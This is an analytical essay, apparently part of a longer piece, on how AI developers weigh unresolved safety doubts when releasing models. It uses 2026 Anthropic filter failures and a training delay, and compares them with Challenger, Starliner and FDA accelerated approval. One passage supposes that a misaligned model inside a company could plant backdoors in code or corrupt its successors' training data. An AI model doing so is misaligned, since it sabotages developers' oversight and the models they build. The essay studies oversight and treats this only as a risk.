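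| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations | No general access |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | Filters trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions |
| 12 June | Government order | Both models unavailable |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber filter | More false alarms in coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85 per cent fewer biology requests rerouted |
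| 1 September | Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5's cyber filter | About 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per coding session |

The August change seems mostly to have made the filter more accurate. Anthropic rewrote the rules that the filter learns from, consulted experts, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous and ambiguous research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

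The September figure reflects a change of policy as well as better accuracy, and a fall in blocked requests does not by itself show that a filter has become more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction to letting the public model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Anthropic was offering this as a feature less than twelve weeks after the government had treated it as grounds for withdrawing the model. This was not a reversal for the company, which had consistently described the behaviour as routine defensive work.

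### Model 2

Model 2, the internal system that Anthropic called exploratory, had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests by the time of the August risk report. There was probably no release decision that doubts could have affected.

Mowshowitz speculated that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might worry it would speed up competitors. The published scores best fit the first explanation. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, but it was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index. Anthropic has not said that it withheld Model 2 for safety reasons.

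### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to steer it safely. According to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the models to safety-related projects.

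Amodei also paused general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". Anthropic had recorded much the same doubt in April, in its update on Mythos Preview. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". If that doubt contributed to the delay, nearly eight months passed before it did so,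 and Anthropic released several more capable models in that time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

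Both can be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one training run without the field losing six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and staff can use what they learn from it to improve the later run. Other companies had not stopped either. The forecast covers only the effect of the training delay, not that of the release pause or the 14-day wait.

A delay of a few days gives society little extra time, but it could still be worthwhile if the aim is to secure the model weights better before there is a more dangerous model to steal. The delay is therefore better judged by what Anthropic has improved by January. Outsiders have little to check this against, because the company named a month for restarting but published no standard that it must meet first. "At least six weeks" allows the company to wait longer if the improvements fall short but doesn't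 require it to.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns. In September he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The release pause depends on a condition, which is better than a date, though "improve" is vague. The pause also cost Anthropic little at first. The company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, and all its current models stayed on sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

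Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would follow. Amodei's broader argument depends on others doing so. He thinks responsible companies can get competitors to follow their example because job candidates and customers reward good practice. If no competitor does, the direct benefit of the delay is limited to what Anthropic fixes in its own systems.

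### A doubt that lost to good metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite hearing a doubt about the new version, and had to reverse the decision within days. It finished the rollout on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas.

OpenAI described its decision to release a new version of its model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The version had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The company released the version on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

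The precise metrics understandably carried more weight than the testers' vague doubt, but the user trials were least reliable for judging flattery. People often enjoy being flattered, so a more flattering model could score better because of the fault. The testers' impression didn't depend on whether users were pleased, so it deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It said afterwards that it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. That policy gives more weight to doubts like those of the testers, though someone must still decide how many uneasy testers are enough to block a launch.

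### A fault that nobody had recorded

The gap in Anthropic's biology filters was harder to catch because nobody had recorded a doubt about it. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of their 133 million exchanges passed through the biology filters. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to The Next Web. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

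A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, along with the logging that should have revealed the fault. Staff could therefore investigate only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

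This conclusion is plausible but relies heavily on the model that did the screening. People could not have replaced the model by reading a random sample. If they had read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.1 per cent, or 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. A useful extra check would be to plant realistic dangerous conversations among the transcripts and count how many the screening model finds.

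Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was open. It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised the report's weapons rating. Raising the rating was right even though staff had found no harm, because the rating described how likely harm was, and people who should have faced a filter had not. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other unknown faults of this kind more likely, a sort of doubt that the February report should have included.

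The two faults lasted for very different lengths of time, probably because users could easily see one and not the other, rather than because one company was more careful. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but few people would notice a filter failing to act, and they would have no reason to complain. Users do complain at once when a filter blocks too much, as they did about Fable 5. Their feedback therefore pushes a company towards looser filters over time, and only deliberate testing pushes it towards stricter ones.

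### When a release can be reversed

Companies often defend releasing a model despite doubts by saying they can correct it later. The cases above suggest what they need in place to do so.

The company must be able to notice the problem. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, then:

harm before correction = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to act)

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key had given access, without the biology filters, to Mythos Preview, which was then supposed to be limited to selected organisations. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but almost all the exposure had already happened, so a faster response would have made hardly any difference.

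Monitoring also requires records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks. If a gap like the one in the biology filters had lasted eleven months in that traffic, staff could have examined only about the last month of it. In September the company let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it had a new system ready that stores the data on the customer's side. Customers had good privacy reasons to ask for this, and the filters still screened requests as they arrived. But for a time Anthropic lost some of its ability to find out later what the filters had missed.

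A provisional release also needs a trigger, a finding named in advance that would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model, much as drug regulators can approve a medicine on condition of later trials. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 did not name one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to a recall over a narrow jailbreak, saying that the same standard applied to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Its position would have been stronger if it had already said what finding would justify a recall. The company expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it could have announced in advance how it would respond to one.

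Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A trigger for reversing a release should come well before such attacks, for instance when outside testers can reliably reproduce a universal jailbreak.

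Someone must then have the power to withdraw the model and be willing to do so. The June order showed that Anthropic can, at short notice, switch off a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the company acted because the law required it to, and it objected. It is much less certain that Anthropic would do the same voluntarily over a disputed finding. Withdrawal is easier when users have another model to use. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, and Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. Retiring the old model on launch day makes a release harder to reverse.

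None of these measures works once a model's weights are public. They are not fully effective even when the weights are private, because competitors can use the model's answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Anthropic filters Fable 5's traffic for distillation attempts. Any abilities competitors extract stay in models that Anthropic can't withdraw and that may lack comparable safeguards.

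Some effects outlast the model that caused them. An attacker who has received a working exploit still has it after the company shuts the service down. Inside the company, a misaligned model could leave backdoors in code or corrupt the training data of its successors, and switching it off would not undo either. Anthropic's 14-day wait is aimed at the period before a new model can affect later ones. Two weeks might have been enough to catch something like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI learned of after one week, but the doubt about Astra took 25 days to settle, and the biology filters were off for eleven months.

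## Recorded doubts in experiments, spaceflight and drug approval

AI companies have made too few release decisions with doubts on record to show what usually happens to such doubts. Researchers have studied related choices in experiments by varying how a doubt is worded or disclosed and observing what people do. Space agencies and drug regulators have made real decisions with known outcomes, but nobody can rerun those decisions without the doubt.

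### Numbers instead of words

Intelligence analysts often avoid putting numbers on their judgments, partly because they fear that a figure would make a guess look solid and encourage leaders to act on it. The fear is reasonable, since many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, as in Ellsberg's experiment.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied how expressing probabilities in words or numbers affects decisions. Their participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read that an outcome was "likely", for example, while others read that it had a 65 per cent chance. They then rated their support for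 acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |
| 208 officials, National War College | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

Numbers did not make any group more willing to act, which is strong evidence against the fear that they would. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker. Among the War College officials, only one of nine combinations of topic and outlook showed a clear effect, a drop of 0.92 in the hostage scenario with middling odds. If numbers had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would look that strong about a quarter of the time. But the Air University officials read the same scenario and reacted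 almost as strongly, so the drop was probably real. Their support for waiting also rose by nearly a full point.

That second group is an internal replication, and no independent replication is well known. The scenarios were fictional, so a wrong choice had no real consequences for anyone.

In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions about foreign affairs. Using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at the task. Numbers may therefore help the person who reads a risk estimate but make the person who writes it too confident. Training can reduce this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

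In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a planned invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30 per cent. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. If the Chiefs had given him the number, he would have known that they expected the invasion to fail, though he might still have approved it.

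### How readers interpret defined terms

Writers can keep using words for probability and define them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues published a test of whether this works, using 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed.

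Readers in every region interpreted the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel defines them. The panel defines "very likely" as at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent, but readers typically put the first lower and the second higher. They came closer to the definitions, and distinguished the terms better, when the sentence gave the range beside the word.

This result has held up well. An earlier US study by some of the same researchers had found the same pattern, and the 2014 samples amount to repeated tests across languages. A separate study, *Lost in translation*, found that British readers departed somewhat from the panel's definitions and Chinese readers much further. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) later built word scales from how people already used the terms.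 Readers understood these better than the official scales in both fields.

None of this shows that better understanding changes decisions, because participants only interpreted sentences and didn't have to act on them. Experts may also read the terms more accurately than the public. Verma, Howgego and Padma quoted N. H. Ravindranath, one of the panel's authors, as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misread a term have no reason to object to it.

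For an AI developer, the effect of this misreading depends on how the developer phrases the doubt. Readers would find "a catastrophe is very unlikely" more worrying than the writer meant, but "the model has very likely crossed the threshold" less worrying. Adding a numerical range after the phrase helps in both cases. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a range every time and to let authors narrow it where the evidence allowed, for example to "Likely (65%–75%)".

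### Near-misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk has not changed.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it in conditions that could damage its wheels. All of them received failure data and estimates of wheel damage, but only some also read about earlier near-misses. Those students were more willing to take the risk. The rover's survival on earlier drives could reasonably reassure only someone who doubted the damage estimates.

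Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin refined the result. They report that people make riskier choices when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but can become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). The way investigators describe an incident could therefore make a later decision either more or less cautious.

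The original researchers found the effect again with hurricanes, but Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, did not find it when real money was at stake. Their 160 participants watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of experimental money, and could trade insurance against that loss. A stop beside the losing field counted as a near-loss.

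Near-losses did not significantly change how much participants valued the insurance when they priced it on their own. In a market, buyers became more cautious and raised their bids by about 0.26 units, roughly a tenth of the average bid. Unlike in Dillon and Tinsley's test, everyone knew the exact odds, so they could learn nothing about the risk from a near-loss. Managers of a new technology are often still working out how dangerous it is. The original effect is therefore most plausible where the odds are unclear, but its size in real organisations is uncertain.

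Leaders may be able to help staff recognise near-misses. Design World described a study of flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that staff recognised more of them when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency.

### Disclosure and worse advice

A written warning may also affect the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, suspected that advisers who admit a conflict of interest feel freer to give slanted advice because they have warned the other side, an effect called moral licensing. Advisers might also exaggerate their advice because they expect the other side to discount it.

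Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the full experiment, in which 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars that held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

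| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers inflated their advice by a further $4.00. Estimators discounted only some of the increase. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to underestimate coins in jars. Individual estimates were more scattered, so the typical error grew. The evidence that disclosure made advice worse is stronger than the evidence that estimators earned less, because the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

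A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided the problem with the coins by using house prices, which people judged more accurately. Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggested price from $236,137 to $255,394.

Sah directly repeated the published house-price study and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, but disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised. Pooled data from the original and the repeat did show that those people were financially worse off under disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a replication register, lists the repeat as successful. Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) reproduced the finding about estimators online by giving people the average advice from the coin study. Their errors averaged $4.85 when the conflict was hidden and $6.49 when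 it was disclosed, measured against what well-informed observers thought the jars were worth.

However, the effect does not always occur. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after a warning. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) offers a possible explanation for the differing results, which is that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms around them and so reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first but increases it where the norm is self-interest. *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure can help when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether. Moral licensing is also less well supported than the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral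 Licensing Effect* reports three failed attempts to reproduce an earlier moral licensing experiment, one of them with 940 people.

The analogy with AI is loose, because a company that lists its doubts is admitting ignorance rather than a motive. But employees of the company that wants to release a model often write its risk report, and a frank limitations section could make them comfortable with a bolder conclusion. Robertson's most useful result is that disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. This supports outside review more than it supports longer lists of limitations.

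### Challenger: a doubt on file for years

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past two rubber seals called O-rings.

NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had years of records about this joint. Tests in 1977 showed that it opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to tighten. Gas first eroded a ring in flight in 1981. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After severe damage on a flight in April 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the bar. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for each later flight, including the last. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer,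 Roger Boisjoly, warned managers in a memo that the joint could cost lives.

The day before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and the company at first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy and another NASA manager challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then met privately, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to put on his "management hat", and the company reversed its recommendation.

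Lund later testified to the presidential commission investigating the accident that NASA normally made contractors prove they were ready to fly, but that night he felt Thiokol had to prove it was not ready. The engineers had a plausible mechanism but little data, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

They also presented their data poorly. They compared only flights that had suffered seal damage, and some of those had been warm. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights below 66°F but on only three of 20 at or above it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be:

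C(20,3) / C(24,7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3%

This somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reached a similar conclusion in 1989 with a model fitted to data from the earlier flights. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. NASA already had the evidence for a delay, but nobody had analysed it properly.

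The shuttle's record of 24 flights without a disaster was also falsely reassuring, since by the method used earlier for clean test results it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that some managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

### How a deviation becomes normal

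In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to meet a schedule. Each time a seal showed damage that the design did not allow for, engineers investigated, found a reason to regard it as tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next flight against the wider limit. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

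Every waiver showed that someone had considered the problem, which made the next waiver easier to sign. When the engineers finally objected, they were arguing against many earlier decisions they had supported themselves. NASA also favoured numerical evidence, and Boisjoly could say only that cold made the joint perform worse, not by how much.

Critics think Vaughan's account excuses the managers too easily, since the schedule pressure was real and Thiokol's engineers had clearly said no. Normalisation of deviance can also explain almost any accident in hindsight, because organisations constantly judge deviations to be harmless and are usually right. A better sign of trouble is when people relax a limit only because nothing has gone wrong so far, without understanding what causes the deviation. NASA repeated this pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally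 damaged Columbia in 2003.

### Starliner: an unexplained fault and another way home

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach. Four of the five worked again, and the crew docked safely.

Ground tests suggested that heat had made a small Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But engineers could not fully explain why thrusters had recovered in space, so they could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe to fly with its crew. On 24 August NASA decided to bring it back without them, citing the uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Its administrator, Bill Nelson, referred to Challenger and Columbia when he explained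 the decision.

NASA had stronger channels for dissent than in 1986, and this time Boeing had to show that the thrusters would work. NASA also had an attractive alternative, because Wilmore and Williams could wait and return in a SpaceX capsule. They did so in March 2025, after about nine months on a mission planned for roughly eight days. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation can act on a doubt it can't resolve, but weaker evidence that it would do so without such an alternative.

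Starliner landed safely in September, but this tells us little about whether the decision was right. Suppose a manager had thought it equally likely that the chance of a fatal failure was 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. After one safe landing, the probability of the more dangerous figure would be:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 49%

It would have fallen by about one percentage point.

In February 2026, NASA published the findings of an independent investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The capsule had briefly lost full control of its motion while approaching the station. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, inadequate testing, poor leadership and a damaged working culture, but the exact technical cause was still not settled. Thrusters had also malfunctioned on the earlier uncrewed flights. Before putting people on board,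 NASA and Boeing had accepted some of these faults without finding the underlying cause.

The same programme therefore handled much the same doubt in opposite ways within a few months. Before launch, the thruster faults were anomalies from earlier flights that had ended well, but by August the capsule had new thruster failures and a crew waiting to come home. The August decision was sound, but the investigators found that arguments over the return had become unprofessional.

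### Artemis II: flying with a known flaw

Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, flew without a crew on Artemis I in 2022. Its heat shield is meant to char and wear away gradually, but pieces of charred material broke off in more than 100 places. Engineers eventually reproduced the damage on the ground. They concluded that during a gentler part of the descent, the outer layer was not porous enough to let gas escape, so the gas built up inside the material and cracked it.

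The next capsule already had a similar shield. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep it and change the return path so that the shield would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracks. An independent review team agreed with NASA's explanation of what caused them. Engineers also studied what would happen if large pieces came away, and judged that the structure underneath would still protect the crew.

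Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-protection specialist, objected publicly that NASA did not understand the failure well enough and was repeating its old mistakes. In January 2026 the agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited outside critics to examine the evidence with the engineers. Camarda was not persuaded, but the flight went ahead.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely on 10 April. NASA's initial inspection found much less char loss than after Artemis I. As with Starliner, the safe return alone is weak evidence of how risky the flight was. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence because it tests the explanation behind NASA's decision. If NASA had misunderstood the cause, changing the path would have been less likely to reduce the damage.

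NASA accepted a recorded doubt in 1986 and again in 2026. Before the Artemis flight, it had found a mechanism for the problem, reproduced it and changed the flight to account for it. With Challenger, it flew the same joint in colder weather than on any earlier launch. Camarda's objection still matters because one flight can't show how much margin remained.

### The drug regulator's table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its reviewers summarise each decision in a benefit-risk table with a column for "evidence and uncertainties" and another for "conclusions and reasons". The table has four rows:

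| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | How severe it is, and what is unknown about its course | How much patients need a treatment |
| Current treatments | How well they work, and for whom | What need remains unmet |
| Benefit | Trial results and their weaknesses | Whether the benefit is convincing and worthwhile |
| Risk and its management | Known harms, and gaps in the safety data | Whether labels, monitoring or later studies can control the risk |

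The layout requires reviewers to write their conclusion beside each doubt and weigh the rows together in a final summary. A reader can see whether a weakness in the evidence affected the conclusion about benefit or only led to a new warning label. AI developers rarely state this connection, and they could copy the format with little effort.

The FDA deliberately leaves the weighing to judgment rather than a formula. The seriousness of the condition matters a great deal, so reviewers may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment than about another pill for mild pain. The table makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but a reviewer can still give a doubt too little weight.

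### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve a drug while a doubt remains. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition if trials show an effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must usually then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or better. The FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently.

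Accelerated approval gives patients earlier access to a drug and requires a specific trial to address the remaining doubt. It works only if someone finishes the trial. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date.

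Completed trials often fail to show a benefit too. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43 per cent) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine gained it without showing such a benefit. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

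A regulator that approves promising drugs early should expect some to fail their confirmatory trials, so a failure does not prove that the early approval was a mistake. Conversions to full approval without a shown benefit are more troubling, because they suggest that regulators can relax the standard once patients and doctors depend on a drug.

### Aducanumab

The hardest test of this system was aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that a high dose slowed decline by about 22 per cent compared with a placebo. The other trial, which was nearly identical, showed no benefit.

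The FDA's clinical staff found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the agency asked outside advisers whether that trial, on its own, gave strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. Ten said the trial could not serve as the main evidence given the other results, and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval anyway, a route it had not asked its advisers to consider. It did so because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and it judged this reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial.

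Supporters could argue that patients with a fatal disease and few options should be free to take the chance. Later evidence gave the surrogate some support, since another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial. But the effect was modest, and one drug's success does not establish that another works. High doses of aducanumab also caused brain swelling or small bleeds in roughly 40 per cent of trial patients, often without symptoms.

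The doubt had more effect outside the FDA. Some leading hospitals declined to offer the drug, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Sales remained tiny. In January 2024 Biogen announced that, for business reasons, it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which was supposed to settle the doubt but had not done so.

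In December 2022 two congressional committees criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Congress also let the FDA require that month that companies have a confirmatory trial under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made such approvals easier to withdraw. Even so, outsiders could see the vote, the statistician's objection and the change of approval route. AI developers' policies do not require them to publish comparable objections from their advisers.

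### What carries over to AI releases

The experiments support some easy changes for AI developers, such as printing a range beside every probability word, but they don't show how much these changes would affect a release decision. The participants were students, members of the public and national security officials. None of the experiments tested AI executives, who know more about their subject and have far more to gain from a release.

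The lesson about near-misses probably applies to AI releases too. After models got into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic raised a risk rating and OpenAI tightened its security, so both treated the incidents as warnings. The less obvious danger comes from a series of releases made under the same doubt with no visible harm. Each can seem to prove that the doubt was exaggerated, as each shuttle flight did, even though a safe outcome is only slightly more likely when the risk is small than when it is moderate.

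The burden of proof matters in AI as it did on the eve of the Challenger launch. NASA could have waited for a warmer day without losing much, but an AI developer may not know what evidence would settle its doubt or how long gathering it would take, which makes the AI decision harder in that respect.

The decision to release an AI model is less independent than a drug approval or NASA's decision on Starliner. The FDA does not sell the drugs it approves, and NASA could overrule Boeing, but an AI developer builds the model, assesses it, profits from it and approves its release. The developer is more like NASA in 1986, which both operated the shuttle and judged its safety. Aducanumab shows that separating the developer from the regulator does not guarantee a sound decision, but the separation gave the public a second set of reviewers and the insurer a further chance to refuse coverage.

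The other large gap is in base rates. Engineers could compare 24 shuttle flights and inspect recovered boosters, and drug regulators have thousands of earlier trials. Developers have released many AI models, but each differs from the last, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a frequency. Developers can measure useful rates for narrower events, such as how often testers get past a filter. They can learn from these as NASA learned from the charred shield, by predicting before release how a safeguard will perform and checking the prediction afterwards.

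Astronauts know they are taking an unusual risk, and patients can refuse a drug, but most people whom a misused AI model could harm have no say in its release. That is a reason to accept less uncertainty than NASA or the FDA does. Competition complicates the comparison. Holding back Starliner did not lead anyone to fly a worse capsule, but AI companies argue that if they held back a model, customers would move to less careful rivals.

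Accelerated approval is the closest model for a provisional AI release. Its record suggests that, besides a trigger for restricting access, the developer needs a named test that would settle the doubt and a deadline for finishing it. The developer should also start the test before launch, as the FDA can now require of drug companies, because it has less reason to finish once the product is on sale.
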